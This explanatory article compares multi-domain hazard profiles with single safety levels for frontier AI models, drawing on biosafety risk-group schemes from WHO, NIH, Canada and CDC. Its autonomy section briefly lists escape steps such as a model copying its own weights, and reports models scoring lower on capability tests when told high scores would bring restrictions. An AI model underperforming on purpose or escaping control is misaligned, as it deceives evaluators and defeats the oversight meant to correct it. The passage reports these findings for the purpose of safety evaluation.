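# Hazard profiles across several domains versus a single safety level for frontier AI models

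## What is a hazard profile, and what is a single safety level?

A hazard profile of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a list of ratings, one for each area in which the model could contribute to severe harm. A single safety level is one rating for the whole model. Both are used to classify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test for dangerous abilities before release. A model that can write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long computer tasks without supervision may be dangerous at one of these and close to harmless at another. A profile shows this difference, which a single level may hide.

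Developers rate models to decide what precautions to take. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may filter requests to the model, limit who can use it, delay its release, or more closely guard its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Customers and regulators seldom see the full test results, so they often have to rely mainly on the rating.

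### Hazard and risk

Safety specialists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which are near synonyms in everyday English. The World Health Organization's *Risk assessment* (2020), a guide for people who work with dangerous microbes, defines a hazard as an object or situation that can harm whoever comes into contact with it, and risk as the combination of an incident's likelihood and the severity of its consequences. A vial of virus in a locked freezer is the same hazard as that virus in a machine that sprays fine droplets into the air, but the risk at the machine is far larger, and larger still if its operator is untrained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines both terms in almost the same way.

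An AI model's hazard lies in its capabilities, meaning what it could help a person do, or do on its own, without safeguards. Safeguards lower the risk but don't change the hazard. For example, Anthropic released one model under two names in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use, with extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards, so the two have the same hazard profile but different levels of risk.

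A model's hazard rating depends partly on conditions outside the model. Testers often express a capability as uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of doing something compared with the other tools available, and those tools change over time. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold fixes the comparison at the tools available in 2021. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and accepted that a model might later drop to a lower class if defences against biological or cyber attack improved. A hazard rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and baseline.

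### The four domains

Only very large harms count here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for testing models for dangerous capabilities, covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic used nearly the same figures in 2023, but also required that the model directly cause the damage and that the damage would not have happened otherwise. Insults, bias and ordinary fraud can matter too, but they fall outside both definitions. Four domains come up repeatedly as routes to harm on that scale.

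In the biological and chemical domain, the fear is an attack by people who could not have made the weapon without the model. They might be novices who produce a known agent, or experts who develop a new one with high mortality and easy transmission, which OpenAI estimates could kill millions. The most direct measurement is an uplift study, which compares how well participants do a laboratory task with the model's help to how well others do it with only the internet. Since work on actual weapons could breach national laws or treaties, researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as culturing low-risk bacteria. They also give models written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Such a score is good evidence of the model's knowledge but weaker evidence that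 a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon. Results from uplift studies have been mixed. Early ones, with small samples and weaker models, found little or no effect, while a later one found that the model helped substantially.

Severe harm in the cyber domain would be, for example, an attack that disables critical infrastructure or breaks into military or industrial systems, carried out by a person or small group who could not have managed it without the model's help. Testers measure cyber capability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must get past security defences or find hidden information, and with benchmarks built on known flaws in real software. Results depend heavily on the choice of exercise. In 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students but solved no challenges in a professional one. Results in this domain tend to become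 outdated quickly, as this one has. In September 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the higher of its two capability thresholds for cybersecurity.

Autonomy concerns systems that act outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. Testers break this scenario into the steps a system would have to complete, such as obtaining computing power, passing an identity check or copying its own weights to a new machine, and count how many the model completes. Anthropic's 2023 policy set the threshold at a 50% success rate over a list of such tasks. Loss of control does not require a human attacker to supply the intent, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a harmful propensity and an enabling environment as conditions for it, alongside sufficient capability. Propensity also interferes with the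 measurement, because some models have scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A low rating in autonomy may therefore deserve less trust than a low rating in other domains.

The harm from automating AI research is indirect. A model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that dangerous abilities arrive in every other domain before anyone has prepared for them. Measuring this risk is more like auditing the developer's own company than giving the model an exam. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or at a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly caused. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that has the same effect as giving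 every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024.

Whoever designs a hazard profile chooses how many ratings it contains and what each one covers. Until April 2025, for example, OpenAI had one category called Model Autonomy. It then split the category, keeping AI self-improvement among the areas it tracks most closely and moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a group of areas that need further study, which also includes nuclear and radiological threats.

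### From several ratings to one

Suppose an assessor rates each of four domains from 1, for no meaningful contribution to severe harm, to 4, for the gravest contribution. The profile is then an ordered list of four numbers, or a vector. A single level is one number on the same scale, or a scalar. To produce it, the assessor needs a combination rule, which is a fixed procedure for turning the domain ratings into one level. Anyone who publishes a single level has used such a rule, even if they didn't write it down.

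Take two invented models, Alder and Birch. Alder is strong in biology and poor at hacking, and Birch is the reverse.

| Model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Autonomy | AI research | Highest rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |
| Birch | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.75 |

The highest-domain rule gives a model the rating of its worst domain, so Alder and Birch are both at level 3. Averaging also gives them the same result, as does any rule that treats the domains as interchangeable, because their ratings are the same four numbers in a different order. An assessor who thinks biology matters more could count it double, which moves the averages to 2.0 for Alder and 1.6 for Birch, but both round to 2 if the published level has to be a whole number. Even where weights do keep the models apart, readers cannot tell from the published number which domain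 is responsible.

Real assessments can also be profiles, with separate findings that are useful without being combined into a single level. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and judged it below the threshold for automated AI research.

### The comparison with biosafety

Single levels for dangerous things are much older than frontier AI. Microbiologists sort pathogens into four risk groups, RG1 to RG4, by the danger each poses to individuals and the community, considering factors such as how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. Laboratories have a separate scale of containment levels, which the United States calls biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level is a set of precautions covering the design of the room and how people work in it. A microbe's risk group and containment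 level often have the same number, but they can differ because the right precautions also depend on what the staff intend to do with the microbe.

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels (BSLs) when it introduced them in September 2023. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1, the Claude model of the time was ASL-2, and each higher level required stricter precautions. Anthropic had borrowed the scale for laboratories rather than the one for microbes. According to a footnote in the policy, "ASL-N" refers mainly to a set of safety measures, as BSL-N does, but Anthropic also found it convenient to call a model "ASL-3" if its capabilities called for ASL-3 measures. Because the same label described both safeguards and models, readers could easily mistake a statement about precautions for one about hazard. Since October 2024, Anthropic has used the term only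 for safeguards.

Cases like Alder and Birch could also arise in practice under the 2023 scale. A model qualified as ASL-3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. A chatbot with expert knowledge of pathogens but no ability to act alone would have been in the same class as a capable autonomous agent that knew no biology.

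Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is limited because the highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that exist today, whereas ASLs above the capabilities of the time were for systems that nobody had built. A biosafety committee can look up how a virus spreads and how often it kills. Anthropic had no such data for ASL-4 systems, so it left the level undefined and promised to define it by the time the company reached ASL-3. When it announced the policy, Anthropic called the BSL system "relatively stable" and expected to have to revise its own levels quickly.

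The limit has moved since then but still exists. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Its tests had not shown definitively that the model was over the threshold, but the company could not rule it out. Any level above the best current model still describes hypothetical systems. This matters for the choice between a profile and a level because anyone writing a scale for unbuilt systems has to guess which abilities will arrive together, whereas a known pathogen's combination of properties is already on record.

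Whether two models with different hazard profiles, such as Alder and Birch, belong in one class depends on what the class is for. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI requires the same standard of security for a model rated High in biology as for one rated High in cyber, so someone protecting the weights from theft could treat the two alike. An engineer building filters would have to treat them differently, because a filter that catches questions about toxins won't stop a request to break into a hospital network. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber, but not of one rated High only in biology.

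## How do biosafety authorities turn several properties of a pathogen into one risk group?

A pathogen's risk group combines several properties into a single level. One virus may kill most of the people it infects but hardly spread, while another may spread through a whole school but rarely kill anyone. These viruses differ as much as Alder and Birch do, but a biosafety authority has to put each in one of four groups. WHO and the US authorities describe the groups and leave most of the weighing of properties to experts. Canada also publishes its rule for combining the properties, so anyone can apply it to a pathogen and see which ones determine the group.

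### The factors and the four groups

WHO asks each country to draw up its own classification. Alfaisal University's *Classification of Infective Microorganisms by Risk Group (WHO)* reproduces the four factors that WHO wants countries to take into account:

- pathogenicity, which is the organism's ability to cause disease
- mode of transmission and host range, meaning how the organism travels and which species it can infect
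- the local availability of effective preventive measures, such as vaccines, clean water and control of the insects or animals that carry the disease
- the local availability of effective treatment, such as antibiotics, with some allowance for drug-resistant strains

Most of these properties depend on the place as well as the organism. Transmission, for example, varies with how densely people live, how many are already immune, and whether insects that can carry the microbe are present. Two countries can therefore have good reasons to put the same microbe into different risk groups.

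The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research and sets biosafety rules for it, has its own definitions of the four groups. The table compares WHO's definitions with those in the April 2024 edition of NIH's guidelines for genetic research.

| Risk group | WHO | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| RG1 | Unlikely to cause disease in people or animals | No association with disease in healthy adults |
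| RG2 | Can cause disease but is unlikely to be a serious hazard; limited spread; effective treatment and prevention exist | Disease is rarely serious; prevention or treatment is often available |
| RG3 | Usually causes serious disease but does not ordinarily spread between individuals; effective treatment and prevention exist | Serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment may be available |
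| RG4 | Usually causes serious disease and spreads readily; effective treatment and prevention usually do not exist | Serious or lethal disease is likely; prevention or treatment is not usually available |

NIH considers only the danger to a healthy adult, so a microbe that mainly harms newborns or people with weak immune systems can be placed in a low risk group. The NIH and WHO schemes differ more over contagion, which WHO uses as one of the criteria separating Risk Group 4 from Risk Group 3. NIH's definitions omit it and separate the groups by severity and by whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease.

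Both sets of definitions describe typical cases, and some pathogens don't fit them. A lethal microbe that had no treatment but never passed from one person to another would match WHO's RG4 on treatment and its RG3 on spread. One that spread easily but had a good vaccine would match RG4 on spread and RG3 on prevention. Read literally, NIH's definitions put the untreatable microbe in RG4 and the preventable one in RG3, while the Canadian rule does the reverse.

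NIH's guidelines leave much to the assessor and describe risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process". A draft policy that would replace them may not reduce this subjectivity much. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) lists ten characteristics behind the four groups, including the case fatality rate, the infectious dose, the rate of transmission and the burden on health care systems, but gives no weights for them. NIH is also taking public comments until October 19, 2026, on whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for genetically modified agents.

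### Canada's questions and ratings

Canada's method fills this gap with a form, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Pathogen Risk Assessment Template*, and a fixed procedure. The agency's *Canadian Biosafety Guideline Pathogen Risk Assessment* (2018) explains how to assess a microbe that is uncharacterised or may have been modified. An assessor answers indicator questions about each factor and uses the answers to give the factor an overall rating. The assessor then takes the ratings through a decision tree that ends in a risk group.

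The human risk group depends on pathogenicity, communicability (how easily the agent passes between people) and what the agency calls pre- and post-exposure measures, which are mostly vaccines and drugs. This last factor combines WHO's separate factors for prevention and treatment. The agency also rates new or emerging pathogens on the damage that an escape from a laboratory would do to public health or the economy.

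The guideline defines pathogenicity as the proportion of exposed people who become seriously ill or die. It is the product of infectivity, the proportion of exposed people who become infected, and virulence, the proportion of infected people who become seriously ill or die. If half of those exposed became infected and a tenth of those infected became seriously ill, the pathogenicity would be 5%. Many bacteria that normally live on the human body have extremely high infectivity but almost no virulence, so they rarely cause serious illness.

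In practice assessors seldom have such neat percentages. The template has four indicator questions instead. Three are about likelihood: that exposure leads to infection, that disease shows acute signs, and that disease causes death or serious lasting damage. The fourth is whether some people, such as pregnant women or the elderly, are at greater risk. The assessor then chooses one of four overall ratings:

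- None: the agent is not a human pathogen.
- Low: the agent is an extremely rare opportunist that may cause serious disease in people who are already severely ill or have weak immune systems.
- Moderate: the agent can cause serious disease but is unlikely to.
- High: the agent is likely to cause serious disease.

The number of known cases is a poor guide to a microbe's pathogenicity without a rough idea of how many people have been exposed to it. A few cases suggest low pathogenicity if the microbe is a bacterium that almost everyone carries, but may indicate moderate or high pathogenicity if the microbe is very rare.

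For communicability, the assessor considers the routes into the body, such as swallowing, inhalation, insect bites and broken skin, and then rates how likely the agent is to pass between people in each of four ways: casual contact, intimate contact, contaminated objects (fomites), and insects or ticks that carry the agent (vectors). The route into the body alone doesn't determine the rating. For example, a fungus that people catch by inhaling spores from the environment but never pass on to each other would get a low rating for communicability.

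The questions about vaccines and drugs cover how widely available they are, how well they work, and whether some groups have less access to them. The possible ratings are none, moderate to low, and very high. The highest rating is rare. The template gives measles as an example, because the vaccine is highly effective and most Canadians have received it.

The guideline uses a formula for herd immunity, the protection that a population gets from having enough immune members, to test whether a vaccine protects the whole community:

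Vc = (1 − 1/R0)/E

Vc is the critical vaccination level, the share of the population that has to be vaccinated. R0 is the number of people one typical case infects when everyone is susceptible, and E is the effectiveness of the vaccine against transmission. If only a fraction s of the population is susceptible, one case infects about R0 × s people. The outbreak shrinks once this number is below one, so s has to be less than 1/R0, which means that more than 1 − 1/R0 of the population has to be immune. The formula divides this share by E because more people have to be vaccinated if the vaccine fails in some of those who receive it.

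The guideline's worked example is polio. Estimates of its R0 run from 4 to 7, and the vaccine is 95% effective after three doses. Using the higher R0 gives a herd immunity threshold of (1 − 1/7)/0.95, or about 90%. In 2013, 91% of Canadian children of the appropriate age had received the recommended four doses, so the country had herd immunity by a margin of one percentage point. The calculation is deliberately cautious. An R0 of 4 would have lowered the threshold to 79%. Using the vaccine's effectiveness after four doses, which is 100%, would have lowered it to 86% even with an R0 of 7. Because vaccination rates change, the agency advises assessors to recheck this rating periodically.

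### The human decision tree

The tree starts with pathogenicity. If it is absent or low, the organism is RG1 whatever its other ratings. According to the guideline, the lack of an effective drug is irrelevant if the organism cannot cause disease.

If an agent is moderately pathogenic, the assessor decides whether it is new or emerging. A new or emerging agent goes into RG3 if its release would probably have a significant impact on public health or the economy. All other moderately pathogenic agents go into RG2. The assessor doesn't consider contagiousness or vaccines separately at this stage, but both affect how large an impact the assessor expects.

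Only with high pathogenicity do transmission and community protection have branches of their own. The assessor works through these conditions in order and stops at the first one that gives a result:

1. If the agent is unlikely or unable to pass between people in any way, it goes into RG3.
2. If it is likely to spread through casual contact or contaminated objects, it goes into RG4.
3. If it is likely to spread through intimate contact and vectors, and those vectors live in Canada, it goes into RG4.
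4. If vaccines or treatments give the community some protection, it goes into RG3.
5. If there is no protection, it goes into RG4 when it could possibly spread by casual contact and also by at least one of the other modes. Otherwise it goes into RG3.

The template adds that each branch "generally" leads to its group, which leaves assessors some room to depart from it.

The Canadian tree puts the earlier imaginary microbe that is lethal and has no treatment, but never spreads, into RG3 at the first condition. It puts the lethal one that spreads easily but has a good vaccine into RG4 at the second condition, before anyone considers the vaccine. NIH's definitions gave the opposite result because they rely on treatment and prevention, whereas the Canadian tree relies mainly on spread.

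Because of this order, vaccines and drugs matter less than you would expect from their place on the form. An assessor reaches their branch only with a highly pathogenic agent that the first three conditions have not placed in a group, and their rating can change the result only if that agent could spread by casual contact but probably wouldn't. Even then, the ratings "moderate to low" and "very high" lead to the same group. The herd immunity calculation helps an assessor choose between those two ratings, so by itself it doesn't change the human risk group in this branch.

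### Real pathogens in the tree

The guideline gives the risk groups of several pathogens but not the factor ratings behind them, so readers who want to test the tree have to infer the ratings from the definitions.

*Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, is the simplest case. Its pathogenicity is high because it is likely to cause serious disease, but it hardly ever passes from person to person. The tree therefore puts it in RG3 at the first condition, and the guideline also lists it as RG3.

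Ebola virus has high pathogenicity too, but it spreads through the body fluids of sick people and objects contaminated with those fluids. If the assessor considers spread by contaminated objects likely, the result is RG4, which again agrees with the guideline. A more hesitant assessor might rate both casual contact and contaminated objects as possible rather than likely routes. Ebola would then be in RG4 only while the community had no protection against it, and a vaccine could move it to RG3.

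Protection does not change the risk group of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV). The virus causes fatal disease and spreads by intimate contact, but it isn't airborne, doesn't survive long outside the body and does not spread through insects. An assessor who counts the available drugs as protection gets RG3 at the fourth condition. Without any drugs, HIV would still be in RG3, because casual contact cannot spread it. Its official group is also RG3.

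Measles virus is harder to place. It can cause serious disease, but most patients recover, so it seems to fit the definition of moderate pathogenicity better than high. A moderate rating puts it in RG2 because it isn't new, while a high rating puts it in RG4 because it spreads so easily through casual contact. One step in pathogenicity therefore changes the result by two risk groups. The vaccine doesn't affect the risk group in either case, even though measles is the template's example of very high community protection. The template doesn't give the virus's risk group.

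The 2009 H1N1 influenza virus moved to a lower risk group even though it was still the same virus. Its symptoms were generally like those of seasonal flu, although younger people tended to have more severe ones, so its pathogenicity would naturally be rated moderate. But it was new, and the pandemic it caused cost health services billions of dollars. The tree places such an agent in RG3, as the Public Health Agency of Canada did at first. Later the strain established itself in the population, health authorities around the world added it to their seasonal vaccine campaigns, and its impact diminished. The agency then moved it to RG2, since the population now had some immunity and a vaccine.

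H1N1 also fits poorly into the agency's general description of the groups, which has one entry for the risk to the individual and another for the risk to the community:

| Risk group | Individual risk | Community risk |
|---|---|---|
| RG1 | None or low | Low |
| RG2 | Moderate | Low |
| RG3 | High | Low |
| RG4 | High | High |

The new virus was a moderate risk to most individuals and a high risk to the community, and no risk group has that combination. RG3 understates the danger to the community and overstates the danger to the individual. The agency presumably chose RG3, the next group up from RG2, because it wanted stricter precautions than RG2 would bring.

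In all four cases where the guideline names a group, the tree can reproduce it with reasonable ratings. But the same agency wrote the tree and classified the pathogens, and it first classified H1N1 years before publishing the 2018 guideline. The matches therefore show that the tree is consistent with the agency's judgement, but not that the judgement was right.

### The animal rating

The agency also gives each pathogen a risk group for animals. This assessment also uses pathogenicity and communicability, but for the species that the pathogen infects in nature. Because routine vaccination is not common among animals, the guideline replaces the factor for vaccines and drugs with one for the impact on the animal population.

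Host range counts only in this impact factor. The template's questions cover how many kinds of animal can catch the disease, whether they live in Canada, whether the pathogen is already there, and how much the affected animals are worth to the economy. Cattle, horses, pigs and poultry are in the highest value class; sheep, goats and bees are in the middle; and dogs, cats, reptiles and rodents are in the lowest. Host range has no effect on a pathogen's human risk group. *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularemia, infects more than 300 species, including mammals, birds and amphibians, but an assessor working out its human risk group would need to know only what it does to people.

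The decision tree for animals also starts with pathogenicity. An agent with no or low pathogenicity goes into RG1. A moderately pathogenic agent goes into RG3 if it would cause significant economic damage and is also likely to spread, either through contact and contaminated objects or through vectors that live in Canada. Otherwise, it goes into RG2. A highly pathogenic agent goes into RG4 if it is in RG4 for humans, and into RG3 if it is not. An agent that could wipe out Canada's cattle but never makes people ill therefore cannot be placed above RG3.

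The assessment produces two risk groups, one for humans and one for animals. If they differ, the higher one determines the containment level. A virus in RG1 for humans and RG3 for animals would normally need a laboratory at containment level 3, although the agency makes a few exceptions for particular pathogens and activities. The highest-domain rule for AI models works the same way, with domains in place of the two populations. Laboratory staff cannot tell from the containment level alone whether the pathogen is a hazard mainly to people or to animals, but the template's summary keeps both risk groups.

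NIH also uses a highest-rating rule, but only as a starting point. Its guidelines suggest that, for an organism with genetic material from several sources, assessors may start from the highest risk group among those sources. They then look at what each piece of genetic material does. The pieces may reinforce each other, which could make the combined organism more dangerous than any of its sources, and it may then need a higher containment level than the initial risk group suggests.

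### What kind of rule this is

Each Canadian tree is an ordered set of conditions, which differs from both an average and a plain maximum. Two invented agents illustrate the difference, with each factor rated from 1 (least dangerous) to 4 (most dangerous). The first agent is harmless but spreads very easily, and no drug or vaccine works against it. The second is deadly but treatable, and it does not spread.

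| Agent | Pathogenicity | Contagiousness | Lack of protection | Average | Maximum | Human decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, spreads easily | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | RG1 |
| Deadly, does not spread | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | RG3 |

Averaging the scores ranks the harmless agent as more dangerous than the deadly one, and taking the maximum ranks them equally. The decision tree correctly ranks the deadly agent higher because contagiousness counts only once an agent has been found harmful.

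A gate makes sense for pathogens because the factors all belong to one route to harm. A microbe has to make people ill before it matters how many people catch it or whether doctors can treat them. The domains of a frontier model are mostly separate routes to harm. A model with no biology skills can still break into a hospital network, so a gate that cleared every model with a low biology rating would clear some that are capable of dangerous cyberattacks. The Canadian tree fits better when rating a model within one domain. In biology, for example, an assessor might first ask whether the model gives a novice any real help towards a weapon, and only then how many people could use it that way.

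### Why the agency uses ratings and conditions

Assessors use words such as "moderate" and "likely" partly because they lack the data for a numerical risk assessment, which needs a probability and a size for each harm and a good understanding of how they combine. A numerical assessment can work for a chemical, where standard tests establish a safe dose. For a pathogen, researchers often don't know the infectious dose, and the published studies may be incomplete or contradict each other. More precise inputs would often not change the result anyway, because it only has to be one of four groups.

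The Public Health Agency of Canada also requires assessors to choose a risk group even when they have almost no information. It treats this as an application of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when serious or irreversible harm is possible. The template reflects this policy by not offering "unknown" as an overall rating for pathogenicity, although assessors may choose it for communicability or community protection. If direct evidence is missing, they have to estimate pathogenicity from evidence about animals, related microbes or past exposure.

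In one of the guideline's examples, a fungus grows on plants that people eat and nobody has fallen ill from it, which is evidence that it is harmless. In the other, a microbe has only ever existed inside secure laboratories. The absence of cases then means very little, because hardly anyone has had the chance to catch it, so an assessor may not rate the microbe's pathogenicity as low on those grounds.

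The other reason is that two experts can read the same studies and disagree, and the agency wants the risk group to be the same whoever does the assessment. Assessors therefore answer the same questions in the same order and record their reasons, sources and assumptions. The tree fixes in advance how to weigh one factor against another. The agency says that it built its view of acceptable risk into both the rating criteria and the tree, so individual assessors do not have to decide how much risk the public should bear. Anyone who wants an official classification for a new agent sends the completed template to the agency, which validates the assessment and confirms the group.

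The guideline reports no trial of whether assessors using the method agree. They have the most room to disagree about pathogenicity, since the guideline gives no percentage to separate "unlikely" from "likely" to cause serious disease. This distinction often determines the risk group. For a familiar virus that spreads by casual contact, rating pathogenicity "high" instead of "moderate" moves the virus from RG2 to RG4, even if the assessors agree about everything else.

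## What does a pathogen's risk group leave out, and where is it recorded?

A pathogen's risk group gives the overall result of an assessment but not the ratings behind it, so very different microbes can share a group. For a time, Canada's Risk Group 3 included both the 2009 H1N1 flu virus, which spread easily but was unlikely to cause serious disease, and the anthrax bacterium, *Bacillus anthracis*, which is likely to cause serious disease but does not spread easily. The group alone therefore doesn't show whether a pathogen is mainly a danger to the person infected or to the people they meet.

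HIV is in RG3 too. Unlike anthrax and the 2009 flu, it still has no vaccine, although drugs can control it for decades. A laboratory manager planning staff vaccinations would have to treat these three agents differently, and the risk group does not show this.

A risk group leaves out more about spread among animals than among people. In Canada's definitions, which ABSA International's *Risk Group Database* reproduces, the risk of spread among people is low for RG3 and high for RG4, but the risk of spread among animals can be anywhere from low to high in either group. A farmer therefore learns almost nothing from the group about whether an escaped microbe would stay in one barn or spread through every herd in the province. Belgium avoids this problem by defining separate classes for human, animal and plant pathogens, so a microbe that infects both people and cattle can have two ratings.

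### Why national lists disagree

ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, lists each microbe's classifications in several countries side by side. Many of them match. For example, *Acanthamoeba castellanii*, an amoeba that can infect people, is in group 2 on the Belgian, Canadian, EU, German and UK lists. Lists may differ because the facts available at the time, the local conditions or the rules for combining them were different.

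Anthrax shows how a pathogen's risk group can depend on the rule used to assign it. NIH's guidelines list *B. anthracis* in RG2, one group lower than Canada does. The bacterium is the same in both countries and their hospitals have much the same antibiotics, so neither biology nor local conditions can explain much of the difference. Canada's decision tree puts every highly pathogenic agent in RG3 or RG4, however treatable the disease is. NIH's definitions give treatment more weight, and antibiotics work against anthrax if doctors give them early enough. But NIH also describes RG2 diseases as rarely serious, which doesn't fit anthrax well, so expert judgement probably played a part.

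Some disagreements follow from the definitions alone. Under the EU's definition, a group 3 agent may spread to the community if effective prevention or treatment usually exists. A deadly, contagious virus with a good vaccine fits that description, but the Canadian tree would put it in RG4.

Two countries can correctly apply the same rule and still put the same virus in different risk groups, because local conditions differ. The Canadian decision tree counts spread by insects only if those insects live in Canada, so a warmer country that adopted the tree for its own insects could reach a different group.

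Other differences arise only because entries date from different years or are missing. The database's EU entries date from 2000, nine years before the H1N1 pandemic, while its NIH entries are from 2024. Belgium and Germany put *Abiotrophia defectiva*, a bacterium that can infect people, in group 2, but the fields for the NIH, Canada, the EU and the UK are blank. Those authorities may never have classified it, so a blank field doesn't mean they consider it harmless.

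### Data sheets, exceptions and security lists

Biosafety authorities keep much of the missing detail in other documents. A Canadian laboratory worker can consult a microbe's pathogen safety data sheet for details such as how it infects people, how long it survives outside the body and which disinfectants kill it. The sheet is closer to a hazard profile than the risk group is, but it is mostly prose, so comparing fifty microbes would take a long time.

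Separate documents also record exceptions to the usual precautions. During an outbreak, the Public Health Agency of Canada may issue a Biosafety Advisory that lets laboratories do certain lower-risk work under lighter containment. For example, staff might test patients' samples for an RG3 pathogen at containment level 2, with additional requirements, so that patients get their diagnosis sooner. The agency also uses Biosafety Directives to adjust containment for named agents. The risk group does not have to change in either case, because the microbe is as dangerous as before and only the work is safer.

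The risk of deliberate misuse is also separate from a pathogen's risk group. Risk groups were developed mainly to protect laboratory staff and the public from accidents, where contagion matters a great deal. But an attacker can spread a pathogen on purpose, so one that never passes between people may still make a weapon. The United States keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that it controls more tightly because of the harm they could do if misused. The list includes *B. anthracis* but not HIV, even though Canada puts both in RG3. Canada has its own list of "security sensitive biological agents" and also asks assessors to note whether a pathogen is on the US list or that of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls.

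ABSA International's database shows select agent status in separate fields next to the risk groups. Singapore instead accounts for misuse in its legal schedules, which divide RG3 agents into two parts, one of them for agents that someone could turn into weapons. Both methods let a reader tell a contagious microbe from one that is attractive to terrorists. A reader couldn't do so if a country simply moved every potential weapon up a risk group.

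### The end of the automatic containment level

Laboratories have often treated the risk group as if it determined the containment level, so that an RG3 microbe needed a level 3 laboratory. WHO encouraged this for years by describing the two scales together in its manual. In the *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* (2020), WHO instead asks laboratories to assess the risk of their work case by case and match their precautions to it.

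The assessment has five steps: staff gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy for controlling them, choose and put in place the control measures, and later review how well these work. Every laboratory starts from core requirements that cover basics such as good technique, training, protective equipment and waste. WHO assembled these requirements from parts of the manual's previous edition, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*. A laboratory whose assessment shows a greater risk adds what the manual calls heightened control measures.

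WHO's main reason for the change was that people had confused the danger of the microbe with the danger of the work, which also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are. Changes in technology had made this confusion more harmful. When WHO published the previous edition in 2004, laboratories often diagnosed infections by growing the microbe. Many now use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which detects the microbe's genetic material and is far less risky, as WHO pointed out when it released the new edition. A clinic that only runs PCR tests gains little from a room designed for growing live virus, and if it must have one but cannot afford it, its patients may go without the test. WHO therefore presented the change partly as a way to give more people access to diagnosis.

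US guidance also treats the risk group as one factor in choosing a biosafety level, alongside the route of transmission, the laboratory procedures and the experience of the staff. Anthropic later made a similar separation when it decided to use its AI Safety Levels only for safeguards.

WHO's 2020 manual still includes risk groups among the approaches on which a government can base its regulations.

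### Two scores for one influenza virus

A public health agency deciding which animal flu virus to develop a vaccine against needs to compare many viruses, and a risk group is too coarse for that. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and outside experts developed the *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* to make this comparison. It covers influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not yet in people, and scores each one separately for emergence and impact. Emergence is how likely the virus is to gain the ability to spread continuously between people, and impact is how much it would harm public health if it did.

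Both answers use the same ten elements. Specialists score each one from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most dangerous, so a high score for population immunity means few people are immune. In June 2024, experts from six US government bodies scored an H5N1 bird flu virus from a person in Texas who caught it during an outbreak in dairy cattle. The table gives their average scores and the two sets of weights, from CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024).

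| Element | What it measures | Score | Emergence weight | Impact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | How often people catch it, and in what circumstances | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 0.1429 |
| Transmission in animal models | Spread between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 0.0336 |
| Receptor binding | How well it attaches to human cells | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.0646 |
| Population immunity | Existing immunity in people | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 0.1929 |
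| Infections in animals | Which species it infects, and their contact with people | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.0100 |
| Genomic analysis | Genetic diversity and known danger signs | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 |
| Antigenic relatedness | Similarity to existing vaccines | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.0846 |
| Global distribution in animals | How widespread it is | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 |
| Disease severity | How ill it makes people or animals | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.2929 |
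| Antiviral treatment options | Whether drugs are likely to work | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.1096 |

To get each total, CDC multiplies every score by its weight and adds up the results:

Total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₀r₁₀

Here r is an element's score and w is its weight for the question. The Texas virus scored 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact, both in the moderate band (4.0 to 7.9).

The weights depend only on the order in which experts rank the elements for each question. The element in place k gets

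wₖ = (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/10)/10

so the first gets 0.2929 and the last gets 0.01. This is the average of all the sets of ten weights that add up to one and respect the ranking. It spares experts from having to decide whether, say, receptor binding deserves 14% or 17%, but it also concentrates the result in a few elements. The top three account for 63% of the weight in each question.

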